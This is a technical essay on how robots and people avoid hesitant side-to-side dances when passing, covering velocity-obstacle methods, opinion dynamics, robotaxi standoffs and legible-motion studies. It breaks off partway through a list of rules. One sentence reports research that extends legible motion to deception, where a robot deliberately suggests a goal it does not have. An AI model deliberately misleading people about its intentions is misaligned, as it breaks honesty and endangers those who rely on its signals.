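A holding time may not end a dance between two robots. If both hold for half a second and start together, they switch sides together every half second. Choosing the holding time at random usually breaks this pattern. Suppose each robot picks a time between 0.3 and 1.3 seconds and needs 0.1 seconds to notice that the other has moved. The robot with the shorter time moves first, and the other sees the way is clear and stays put. The first attempt fails only if the two times are within 0.1 seconds of each other, which happens 19 per cent of the time. When it succeeds, the average wait is about 0.6 seconds. A shared convention, or an early signal of which side each robot will take, can prevent the conflict.

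An engineer can also test whether people are reacting to the robot by having it hold its side in a randomly chosen half of encounters, unless there is a risk of collision. If people reverse course much less often in those encounters, the robot's switching was causing some of their reversals in the other half.

### How both parties avoid each other and then turn back

In a reciprocal dance, the two parties disagree about which side to pass on. Some collision-avoidance methods make robots oscillate even when they agree. One widely used method relies on velocity obstacles. For robot A, the velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of velocities at which A would eventually hit B if B kept its current velocity. On a graph of velocities, this set is a cone with its tip at B's current velocity. In each cycle, A chooses a velocity outside the cone, usually the one that leads most directly to its goal.

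This works well when B doesn't react. Suppose instead that B is another robot using the same method. Each robot is 0.8 metres wide, they are 5 metres apart, and each drives straight at the other at 1 metre per second. To miss each other, they need a relative sideways speed of 0.32 metres per second.

1. Each robot assumes that the other will go straight, so each moves to its own left at 0.32 metres per second. Together they are separating at about 0.65, twice the speed they need.
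2. In the next cycle, each robot sees the other moving aside fast enough to prevent a collision on its own. The straight course now looks free, and it leads directly to the goal, so both robots return to it.
3. They are on a collision course again, and the sequence repeats.

Van den Berg and colleagues show that this follows from the symmetry of the method. If A's new velocity is safe against B's old one, then B's old velocity is safe against A's new one, so each one's old course looks free again just after both have changed course. The robots in the example move sideways about half the time, so they may still get past each other, but their paths are jagged.

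Their remedy, the reciprocal velocity obstacle, shares the correction between the robots. Each robot takes the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the cone. In symbols, the rule forbids robot A a new velocity v′ if

2v′ − v_A lies in the velocity obstacle of B

where v_A is A's current velocity. In the example, each robot now adds 0.16 metres per second, and together they reach the 0.32 they need. If one of them considered going straight in the next cycle, the rule would forbid it, because the other robot's 0.16 is not enough. Neither turns back.

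Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots using this rule pass on matching sides without colliding or oscillating, as long as each chooses the permitted velocity closest to its current one. The robots can also divide the correction unequally, such as one quarter and three quarters, provided both use the same split.

People don't follow any such split. If a person walks straight on in place of robot B, the robot's first correction supplies only half the sideways speed needed. Each later cycle adds half of what is still missing, so after five cycles the robot has reached 97 per cent of the 0.32 metres per second it needs. At twenty cycles a second, this takes a quarter of a second, if the robot can change speed that quickly. The delay is more serious for a robot that replans slowly or notices the person late, because the sideways speed it needs grows as the gap closes.

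### When they disagree about sides

The proof does not cover most real situations, because robots have to make progress towards a goal. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* that a robot typically chooses the permitted velocity closest to its direct course, not to its current velocity, and that a third robot may force it to choose one even further from its current velocity. Two robots can then pick conflicting sides, and in extreme cases they can keep switching sides forever.

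The hybrid version requires a larger correction to pass on one side than on the other. It compares the robot's current velocity with the centreline of the reciprocal cone. If the velocity lies to the right, the robot has to make only half of the correction to pass on the right, as before, but all of it to pass on the left. Once the robot begins to move right, its velocity lies further to the right of the centreline, which reinforces the choice. The robot can still pass on the left, so this works like a penalty for leaving the previous plan, but the robot doesn't need to store that plan.

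Snape and colleagues tested the three methods on five small wheeled robots, which started evenly spaced around a circle and all drove to the opposite side. With plain velocity obstacles, the robots oscillated and their paths were jagged. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, the robots danced at the start, and their paths were jagged there. With the hybrid version, the robots neither oscillated nor danced, and their paths weren't jagged. The paths come from example runs, so they don't show how often each method fails. An overhead camera tracked the robots to within a centimetre, which is more accurate than many robots can manage with their own sensors.

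Snape and colleagues also made one robot drive at constant velocity and ignore the rest. The others avoided it using the plain velocity obstacle, which does not assume that the other mover will help. Two of them sped up and crossed in front, while a third slowed down and crossed behind. However, the robots did not have to work out which mover would cooperate. Snape and colleagues leave that problem open, but a robot among people has to solve it. One approach is for the robot to compare a person's first sideways movements with the share of the avoidance expected of them, and to make the whole correction itself if the person does not seem to respond.

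### Two robots that simulate each other

*The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), by Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, describes a test of more elaborate prediction. Before each move, a robot internally simulates its possible next actions, predicts the resulting paths and collisions, and chooses accordingly. In nearly all of the group's earlier experiments, only one robot could do this. Mathias Schmerling and Chen Yang gave the ability to two robots and sent them towards each other, like pedestrians on a pavement.

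The robots usually passed each other without difficulty, but in 10% to 20% of trials they danced. In one dance, each robot turned five times before they got past each other. Each robot's initial direction was partly random, and Winfield thinks this almost certainly explains why only some trials produced a dance.

All of these results come from simulation, and Yang had only just got the experiment working on real robots. Winfield's group did not yet know what ended the dances. In the left-right game, any small difference in timing or position that makes one party switch without the other is enough to end a dance. Simulating the consequences of each action didn't prevent the dances. It may have made them rarer, but Winfield gives no figures for robots that didn't simulate consequences.

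### Freezing, and relying on people to make room

A robot that assumes people won't react to it can stop altogether in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They concluded that individual predictions and their uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem".

A robot can fail to find a way through a group of people even if it knows exactly where they would walk in its absence. For example, four people, each half a metre wide, might walk abreast towards a robot 60 centimetres wide in a corridor 3 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, they leave five gaps of 20 centimetres, each too narrow for the robot. But the gaps add up to a metre, so the robot could pass if the people closed up a little.

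The remedy that Trautman and Krause proposed is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate probability distribution over each party's possible paths, then adjusts the combination:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

The factor ψ is close to one when everyone keeps their distance and falls towards zero when any two come close. This makes combinations in which people and the robot make room for each other more probable, and the robot follows its own part of a likely combination. In the corridor, these combinations would include people closing up to leave the robot a gap.

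In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended the model and completed 488 runs in dense crowds. Near one person per square metre, their planner performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. An advanced planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as theirs, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. These results are good evidence that modelling cooperation helps when the crowd cooperates.

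The model also creates a risk, because the robot may drive towards a gap that doesn't exist yet and rely on people to open it. Someone looking at a phone or pushing a heavy trolley may not move. If only 80 per cent of people in a building make room, and a conflict has a loss of 100 as in the doorway example, going ahead has an expected loss of 20, compared with 5 for giving way. Success in one crowd doesn't show how often people will make room in another.

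The robot can reduce this risk by approaching slowly and checking, while it can still stop, whether the gap has begun to open. If it hasn't, the robot should plan as if these people will not cooperate. But if the robot always gives way, people may learn to take advantage of it.

### Making indecision unstable

Joint prediction needs a model of how people respond. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, avoid this by giving the robot a rule that makes indecision unstable when someone comes near. The robot measures only where a person is and which way they are heading. It keeps a number z, called its opinion, which is positive if it prefers to move left, negative if it prefers to move right and zero if it is neutral. The opinion changes according to

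dz/dt = −d z + u tanh(α z + γ h + b)

tanh maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. The bias b is a built-in preference for one side, and h is the tangent of the angle between the person's heading and the line from the person to the robot, so h is zero when the person walks straight at the robot.

| Symbol | Meaning | Trials with two people | Head-on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | How quickly the opinion fades | 0.1 | 0.5 |
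| α | Weight on the robot's own opinion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| γ | Weight on the person's heading | 4 | 3 |
| u | Attention, which grows as the person approaches | varies | varies |
| d/α | Critical attention | 1 | 5 |

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero. The second can push it away, because the robot's opinion is one of its own inputs. Suppose the person walks straight at a robot with no bias, so that h and b are both zero. When z is small, tanh(αz) is almost equal to αz, and the equation becomes

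dz/dt ≈ (αu − d) z

If u is below d/α, any small opinion fades and the robot keeps going straight. If u is above d/α, a small opinion grows until the robot settles on left or right. When nothing favours either side, noise determines which, so in the left-right game the robot is choosing a side at random and then sticking to it.

Attention depends on distance. In the trials with two people, for someone heading straight at the robot, it was

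u = u_max × 7⁷ / (7⁷ + x⁷)

where x is the distance in metres. With u_max at 1.5, attention passes the critical level of 1 when the person is about 6.3 metres away.

The opinion steers the robot through another equation:

dθ/dt = k sin(β tanh z + φ)

Here θ is the robot's heading, φ is the direction of its goal relative to that heading, and k sets how quickly it turns. Once the robot has a strong opinion, it turns until its heading is at an angle β from its goal. Cathcart and colleagues use β to trade efficiency for reliability, because a larger β makes the detour longer but leaves the person more room.

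#### Speed and hysteresis

Above the critical level, the robot will leave the neutral state, but perhaps not in time. A small opinion grows at the rate αu − d. With the settings for two people and full attention of 1.5, this rate is only 0.05 per second, so the opinion takes 14 seconds to double. In those trials, the people's headings could also push the opinion away from neutral. For the head-on trials, Cathcart and colleagues used a different formula, in which attention rises exponentially as the person gets closer. Attention exceeds 50 within half a second of the start, and the opinion then doubles in about 0.15 seconds.

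More attention also makes a choice harder to reverse. Above the critical level, the equation has built-in hysteresis, so a robot that is already moving right can continue even if its bias favours left. The size of the margin follows from the equation. If attention is steady and r is its ratio to the critical level, the robot changes sides only when γh + b points the other way by more than

√(r(r − 1)) − arccosh(√r)

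With γ = 4 and no bias, this is a contrary heading of about 3 degrees when r is 1.5 and about 13 degrees when r is 2.5. Cathcart and colleagues used each of these values as the maximum r in their trials with two people. An engineer who raises attention to get a quicker decision should therefore also test how the robot responds to a person who changes sides late.

#### The experiments with people

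In the head-on trials, a person and a wheeled robot started 6.1 metres apart in an open laboratory space, facing each other. The robot had a left bias, a right bias or none. The person followed an instruction to go straight, bear left or bear right. Cathcart and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations five times at each of two values of β, 45 and 30 degrees, for 90 trials in total.

The unbiased robot always picked a side, choosing left and right about equally often when the person walked straight at it. When a biased robot's preference conflicted with the person's course, it first moved according to its bias, then quickly changed to match the person.

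With β at 45 degrees, the robot's path was at least 4 per cent longer on average than at 30 degrees, and its sharpest turn was about 22 per cent tighter, but it generally left the person more room. For each setting of the bias, the robot came closest to people who walked straight on as if unaware of it. When it met these people with no bias, it took longest to choose a side, and the closest distance was similar at both values of β. The larger detour added little room in this hardest case, where a quicker decision might have helped more.

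Because of their instructions, the people did not adapt freely to the robot. The trials show that the robot can break a deadlock by itself, but not what happens when a person hesitates or keeps changing sides. Conditions were also favorable, with no corridor walls and a motion-capture system that tracked markers on the person's hat. The robot drove at constant speed, so it could not slow down to give way.

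In the trials with two people, the robot responded to whichever person was approaching fastest, judged by distance and heading. It passed to the right of two people who walked close together and went between two who were further apart. The rule doesn't keep the robot responding to the same person when two are nearly tied, so an engineer might add a margin for switching.

#### Several robots and one narrow corridor

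Steering to one side doesn't help in a corridor that only one robot can use at a time. The robots have to agree on an order instead. Alghamdi and Park (2025), in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors*, give each robot an opinion of every possible order. For order j, it changes according to

dz_j/dt = −d (z_j − u Σ s_kj − b_j)

where s_kj, between 0 and 1, is the robot's estimate of how strongly robot k favours that order, and the sum covers the other robots. The robots don't communicate. Each one calculates the path that every other robot would take under each order, and compares it with the path that robot has recently taken. The closer the match, the higher the estimate.

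The robot then picks an order at random, giving higher probability to those it rates highly. Suppose one of two robots estimates that the other favours the first order by 0.9 to 0.1. With no bias and the randomness setting at 1, it chooses that order 69 per cent of the time if u is 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time if u is 10. When two simulated robots began with equally strong but opposite preferences, each went first in about half of the runs.

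The number of orders grows very quickly, from 2 for two robots to 6 for three and 120 for five. Alghamdi and Park therefore make each robot consider only the few others most likely to get in its way. They score each pair of robots by

1 / (distance apart + 1) + 1 / (sum of their distances to the entrance + 1)

Two robots a metre apart at the entrance score 1.5. If one is at the entrance and the other is 4 metres away, the score is 0.4.

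In simulation, the method made deadlocks less likely, but it requires each robot to have the others' destinations. That requirement is reasonable in a warehouse but much less so among people.

### The Austin standoff

In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted the video with a short comment. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news site, places the scene in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. It quotes the person who filmed the video as saying that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and came back several times without success.

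One car held its course and another moved, which would have ended a conflict in the left-right game, where a single move clears the way. On a street lined with parked cars, though, reversing a short distance only moves the conflict along the road, unless the car reaches a gap where it can pull in. The Cybercab's movements also resemble the velocity-obstacle oscillation, in which a robot gives way, finds its old course free and returns to it. But the video doesn't show what any of the cars predicted, so it can't confirm that the cause is the same.

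The 凤凰网 article blames the companies' separate algorithms, which can't negotiate with each other, but it gives no source for this. Neither account quotes any of the companies. An incident in San Francisco suggests that this can also happen with cars from one company. Carscoops describes three Waymos that got stuck at a dead end, two of them touching, until an employee cleared the scene. Cars with the same software may even be more likely to make matching moves. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, an AI expert named Banafa attributes such confusion to cautious vehicles that each act independently in a tight space. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's interpretation.

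A stationary car may also be waiting for guidance from remote staff, and to a bystander it looks the same as one waiting for another car to move. Waymo's cars ask for this guidance when they find a traffic light out of order. During a power cut across part of a city, they made so many requests that the staff could not keep up, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026). Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said the company had learned that its cars sometimes need to proceed without an answer.

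A plain driving error can also lead to a standoff. In Austin in early November, a Cybercab ended up nose to nose with one Waymo while another waited behind the Cybercab. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, cites posts on X by the Cybercab's passenger, who wrote that the Waymo in front had turned right at the lights into the wrong lane.

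The October video can show where the cars were and when they moved. To find the cause, an investigator would need the logs of all three cars, aligned to a common clock.

| Possible cause | What a car's log would show |
|---|---|
| Waiting for another car to go | A clear path, but a plan to yield |
| Freezing | Every candidate path failing the collision check |
| Mutual adaptation | Plan switches that follow the other cars' movements |
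| Waiting for remote staff | An unanswered request for help |
| A driving error | A wrong lane or position before the cars met |

More than one of these can apply. In the November case, a wrong turn would explain how the cars came to face each other, but not why the Waymo in front stayed there.

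## Moving so that people can tell what the robot will do

A robot can prevent some standoffs and reciprocal dances by showing early, through its movements, what it will do. In a corridor, for example, it can drift towards one wall while the person is still several metres away. If the person then takes the other side, the robot has less reason to revise its plan.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the robot's intention infer it early and correctly. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the intention would expect. If g is the robot's true intention and ξ is its path,

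legible motion maximises P(g | ξ)

predictable motion maximises P(ξ | g)

A path that is very probable for one intention and almost as probable for another is predictable but not legible. Goyal and colleagues point out that the two properties coincide when efficient motion towards the true goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. For example, nobody would think that a robot driving to the far end of a corridor was heading for the near end. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the distinction to handwriting. Friends expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday handwriting, but the owner writes more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

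### Scoring a path by how early it shows the goal

To calculate legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, the probability of goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where C is the cost of the movement and V_G is the cost of the best route to G from a given point. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. What matters is how much cheaper each goal has become to reach since the start. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part:

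legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the whole movement.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres from a shelf. Two cups stand on the shelf, one 10 centimetres to the left of the hand and the other 10 centimetres to the right, and the robot is going to take the right-hand one. The observer starts with even odds and expects the robot to keep its path short, with a cost of 0.2 per centimetre. The probability of the right-hand cup is then

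1 / (1 + exp(−0.2 (d_L − d_R)))

where d_L and d_R are the distances from the hand to the left and right cups. The table compares a straight path with one that bends to the right.

| Progress towards the shelf | Straight path: position right of centre | Probability of the right-hand cup | Curved path: position right of centre | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0.50 | 0 cm | 0.50 |
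| 10 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.58 | 8 cm | 0.73 |
| 20 cm | 5 cm | 0.71 | 12 cm | 0.87 |
| 30 cm | 7.5 cm | 0.88 | 13 cm | 0.95 |

If the hand approaches the shelf at a steady speed, these four rows have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The straight path then scores 0.60 and the curved path 0.69, so the curved path is more legible. It is also less predictable, because it is 7 per cent longer and an observer who knew which cup the robot wanted would think it only a little over half as likely as the straight one.

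How much the path should curve depends on the scene. Cups that stand closer together need a more exaggerated path. With three cups in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since any bend would suggest one of the others. Obstacles need particular care, because Dragan and Srinivasa's optimiser made the goal clearer by moving a path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect.

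#### When exaggeration stops helping

The formula has no term for "neither cup". If the hand swung 30 centimetres right of centre halfway to the shelf, the formula's probability for the right-hand cup would rise to 0.96, although a real observer might think the robot was reaching for something else or had broken down. In a similar two-goal scene, Dragan and Srinivasa found that their optimiser could exaggerate the motion without limit, so they capped the path's cost.

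They tested the cap with 297 people. Each person watched one of seven videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped the video on recognising the goal. Paths with a moderate cap scored much better for speed and accuracy than the straight path. The score peaked at a cap of 40 and was no better at higher caps, up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path with a cap of 40, and more likely to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

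### From watching a robot to working with one

Animators use the term "anticipation" for a preparatory movement, such as a pitcher's wind-up. In *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, Gielniak and Thomaz applied the idea to robot gestures. They moved the most informative pose nearer the start and found that observers recognised the gestures sooner. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's approach exaggerates the motion through its scoring rule, so it needs no such pose.

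In the original experiment, 432 people recruited online watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects close together. One group stopped the video when they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded quick, correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Another group rated how well each path matched their expectations on a seven-point scale, and gave predictable paths 0.8 points more than legible ones. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation.

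When HERB did the reaching, people did not rate the predictable path more highly. Five people described how they expected HERB to move, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. An engineer who writes a cost function for legible motion is guessing what observers consider efficient, and observers may disagree with each other.

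The first test in a shared task was *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion, all lasting equally long:

| Motion | How the planner produced it |
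|---|---|
| Functional | Found any path that avoided collisions; the experimenters then picked the least legible of a small set |
| Predictable | Minimised the cost, giving a direct reach |
| Legible | Maximised the legibility score |

When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The two kinds of motion did equally well when the cups were far apart, because a direct reach already made the target clear. People took much longer to identify the cup with functional motion than with either of the others.

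On average, this saving did not significantly shorten the whole task, although 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Videos showed that some people identified the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as closer to what they had expected, although a separate group of 16, who only watched videos, chose the predictable motion about 70 per cent of the time. People seem to judge motion as natural when it makes their task easier, so a questionnaire about predictability may measure convenience instead.

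#### Reading the person and signalling to them

In the tea task, only the person adapted to their partner. Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a task in which the robot had to adapt too. A person chose a cup from the left or right of a table, and the robot had to take one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the person had to use the same bin. Eighteen people tried all four combinations of two features. The robot either tracked the person's gloved hand to predict their choice or waited until a cup had left the table, and it moved to the bin either legibly or predictably.

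Legible motion raised people's ratings of how fluent the teamwork was, how much the robot contributed and how capable it was. Predicting the person's choice produced no significant improvement of its own. Of the fourteen people who thought one version was clearly best, seven chose the one with both features.

The two features also interacted, with the person and the robot moving at the same time most often when exactly one feature was present. Many participants tried to pour in time with the robot instead of finishing quickly, so they did not always need the robot to react faster. The study provides little evidence about dithering, because the robot made one prediction of the person's choice per round and did not revise it. Chang and colleagues also left out rounds in which the hand tracking failed, where an unstable estimate would have done the most harm.

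### Which intention to show in a corridor

A person meeting a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will take much more than where it is going. Goyal and colleagues' first hallway study compared five controllers that differed in what they signalled. Participants rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales. The last two columns, which the researchers added after seeing the results, give the conflict-resolution time (a longer time means an earlier resolution) and the robot's share of the avoidance.

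| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum: reinforces the side that is emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side: signals the side the person seems less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side: signals a random side and keeps to it | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal: reaches its goal and avoids collisions | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
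| Destination: signals the end of the hallway | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

The adaptive-side, fixed-side and destination controllers used the scoring rule described above and weighted the first predicted step ten times as heavily as the tenth. The robot signaled a side by treating a point to the left or right of the hallway's end as its goal.

Participants rated the two adaptive controllers significantly more competent than the other three. They also changed speed less abruptly with all three controllers that signalled a side than with the other two. Signalling the destination was least successful. The clearest way for a robot to show that it is going to the end of a hallway is to drive straight towards it, which keeps the robot in the oncoming person's path. Participants complained that this version "ignored my location".

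The fixed-side controller helps separate the effect of signalling from the effect of following the local convention about sides. It chose sides at random, so only 51 per cent of its encounters ended on the conventional side, compared with 76 per cent for the robot that gave no signal. It still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier. A clear signal therefore helped even when it pointed to the unconventional side. However, people rated this robot no more competent than the one that gave no signal.

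The controllers did not differ significantly in path irregularity, in three of the six workload ratings (time pressure, effort and how well participants felt they had performed), or in participants' agreement that they could tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go". The last result is awkward for a study of legibility, since this was the only question that asked about it directly. The wording may partly explain the result, because the robot always drove to the other end of the hallway. Its destination was therefore obvious with every controller, and the statement did not mention which side of the hallway it would take.

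#### How Social Momentum works

Social Momentum, which Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed before the hallway studies, treats the robot and the person as a pair of bodies that turn about each other as they pass. With Δp as their relative position and Δv as their relative velocity, the pair's angular momentum is proportional to

L = Δp_x Δv_y − Δp_y Δv_x

The sign of L shows which side they will pass on, and its size shows how clear that is. If they walk straight at each other, L is zero. The controller rewards movements that make L larger while its sign stays the same, so a slight lean to one side tends to grow. The opinion dynamics in the previous section have a similar effect.

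A robot can signal in this way with only a small turn while the person is still far away. Suppose a robot moving at 0.33 metres per second and a person walking at 1.1 metres per second approach each other on parallel lines 0.3 metres apart. If the robot turns about 18 degrees away from the person's line, it moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second. Turning when they are 5 metres apart raises the predicted passing distance from 0.3 to 0.65 metres, but the same turn at 1 metre raises it only to 0.37 metres.

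The predicted distance is the size of L divided by the pair's relative speed. Social Momentum therefore rewards almost the same quantity that conflict-resolution time measures, so some of its lead on that measure follows from its design. The measure also improves whenever the robot moves aside early, whether or not the person has understood anything. The competence ratings and people's smoother walking don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the signal helped.

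#### Distracted pedestrians

In their second study, Goyal and colleagues gave 45 new participants earbuds and a phone and had them walk the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it. The participants encountered three of the five controllers. The task distracted them. They reported about twice as much mental demand as people in the first study and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

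| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 2.35 s | 24% |
| Adaptive side | 1.78 s | 23% |
| No signal | 0.81 s | 20% |

Participants' ratings no longer differed significantly between controllers, but they changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal. This benefit tended to be larger for people who walked faster. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but it appeared to help both about equally. An engineer who relied on questionnaires alone would have missed the benefit to distracted people.

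Both studies tested a slow robot with one person at a time, and the participants came from around a university laboratory. Goyal and colleagues tuned each controller separately, so some of the differences between controllers may be due to how well each was tuned.

### Moving aside early without giving up too much

A robot can also signal early without a model of what the observer believes. Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, multiply the cost of each planned step by a markup factor:

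total cost = Σ μᵗ × cost of step t, with μ greater than 1

Later manoeuvres incur a larger penalty, so the planner turns sooner. With μ at 1.1, for example, the penalty for a swerve ten steps ahead is 2.6 times that for the same swerve now.

On its own, this could make the robot do all the avoiding. The planner therefore has an inconvenience budget, which limits how much worse its path may be than the one it would take if nobody were there:

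(cost of path − cost of ideal path) / cost of ideal path ≤ budget

With a budget of 0.1, a path that would ideally cost 10 may cost at most 11. To predict how the two will share the avoidance, the planner calculates the robot's best response to the person's likely path, then the person's best response to the robot's, and repeats. It starts each cycle from the ideal path instead of the previous plan, because Geldenbott and Leung found that when the planner reused the old plan, one party gradually came to move aside more than the other. Starting from the ideal path avoids this unfairness but removes a source of continuity between plans, so an engineer who adopts it should check how often the passing side changes between cycles.

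This planner treats the budget as a firm limit but not the clearance between robot and person, so it can accept a path that passes too close when the person needs more room than the budget allows. A robot using it needs a separate collision check. Geldenbott and Leung report safer and more fluent encounters than with other planners, but they tested it in simulation, though people controlled the simulated pedestrian in some trials.

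Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, tested early signalling with a real delivery robot and 42 employees of the company that built it. In a mock-up of a residential hallway, the robot drove down the middle and moved to the left when a person was 8 metres away. Participants rated this version safer and smoother than versions that drove along the left side and kept going, slowed down or stopped when close to the person, but their walking times did not improve. At a blind corner, where the robot could not see people as far ahead, no version was clearly better.

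The comparison does not isolate the effect of the early signal, because the lane-changing robot also drove 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others and so left people more room. A pilot study with ten people is more informative about timing. Moving aside at 2 or 4 metres seemed abrupt and made the robot feel less safe, while 6 metres felt uncomfortably close and 10 metres confused some people. Some were also anxious about a robot that kept to one side from the start, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. A visible response assured them that the robot had detected them, but keeping a constant distance from the wall did not.

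Shiba and colleagues' person detector sometimes lost a person for a frame, which could have sent the robot back towards the middle. To prevent this, they smoothed the detections with a Bayes filter before using them to trigger the lane change.

### Does a clear signal reduce dithering?

Legible motion should break the feedback loop between a person and a robot that are adapting to each other. Someone who can see early that the robot is keeping left has a reason to choose the other side and stay there. The robot's observations then become more consistent, and its intent estimate settles. In the left-right game, if the robot holds its side, the conflict ends as soon as the person moves to the other one, and a clear signal should make the person more likely to move.

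The hallway results fit this account. Side-signalling robots resolved conflicts earlier, and the people who met them walked more smoothly. But Goyal and colleagues did not report how often the robot or the person reversed course, and a conflict can be resolved early even after several reversals. Their results therefore show that signalling improves coordination, but not that it reduces dithering.

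There is also reason to expect the opposite when the robot's estimate is unstable. In the reaching example, a hand halfway to the shelf is 5 centimetres right of centre on the straight path and 12 on the curved one. If the robot now switches to the left-hand cup, the observer will favour the wrong cup until the hand is back at the centre line. At the same sideways speed, this takes 2.4 times as long from the curved path. A person in a corridor may already have stepped aside by then, in which case the switch creates a conflict that ambiguous motion would have avoided.

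The same mathematics can produce both honest and false signals. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended it to deception, where the robot deliberately suggests a goal it does not have. A robot that signals left and then goes right has the same effect on the person whether or not the false signal was deliberate.

Only indirect evidence suggests that a false start does more harm than an unclear one. In the tea task, functional motion sometimes seemed to head for the wrong cup until the end, and people took far longer to identify the right cup than they did with predictable motion, which was direct but ambiguous. One person said the robot "tricked me". But functional motion was also erratic and inefficient, so misleading starts may account for only part of the delay.

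The hallway ratings provide some counterevidence. The fixed-side robot never withdrew a signal, yet participants thought it less competent than the adaptive-side robot, which could. In these encounters, people seem to have valued a robot that responded to them more than one whose side was fixed. This doesn't show that frequent changes are acceptable, because the adaptive-side robot may rarely have needed to change.

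A direct test of whether an abandoned signal is worse than no signal would compare two robots. The first would clearly signal that it will pass on one side, then switch sides at a set distance from the person. The second would drive straight until that distance and then choose a side. The abandoned signal would be worse if people reversed course more often with the first robot.

### When to change a side already signalled

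Until someone runs that test, an engineer can treat an abandoned signal as an extra cost. Let q be the robot's belief that the person will take the side it has signalled, which would put them in conflict. Let C be the cost of a conflict and S the cost of withdrawing the signal, including the extra travel and any correction the person has to make. Staying costs qC on average, and switching costs (1 − q)C + S. The robot should switch when

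q > ½ + S / (2C)

This has the same form as the fixed penalty for changing sides described earlier, except that S should grow as the signal becomes clearer and the gap closes. With C at 100, a slight turn at long range might have an S of 10, giving a threshold of 0.55. If the robot has moved far to one side and the person is near, S might be 60 and the threshold 0.80. Once S reaches C, switching is never worthwhile, and the robot should slow down or stop instead. These values are illustrative, and an engineer would have to estimate real ones from recorded encounters.

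The robot also needs time to make the new signal clear. Suppose the hallway robot travels at 0.33 metres per second and starts in the middle of the corridor, 5 metres from the person. Driving at 30 degrees to the corridor, it takes 2.4 seconds to get 0.4 metres to one side, and by then the gap is about 1.6 metres. If it then switches to 0.4 metres on the other side, crossing takes at least another 2.4 seconds, even if it drives straight across. If the person needs half a second more to respond, they will have walked 3.2 metres since the switch. That is twice the remaining gap, so a robot this slow can give only one full signal per encounter.

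The rule that follows has five steps:

1. At long range, begin with a small turn towards the preferred side. It is already informative, and the robot can withdraw it cheaply.
2. Move further over once the person begins to take the other side, or when waiting any longer would leave too little time to pass.
3. After signalling, count only evidence from movements the person made after they had time to see the signal. Someone who was already stepping that way may be about to correct.
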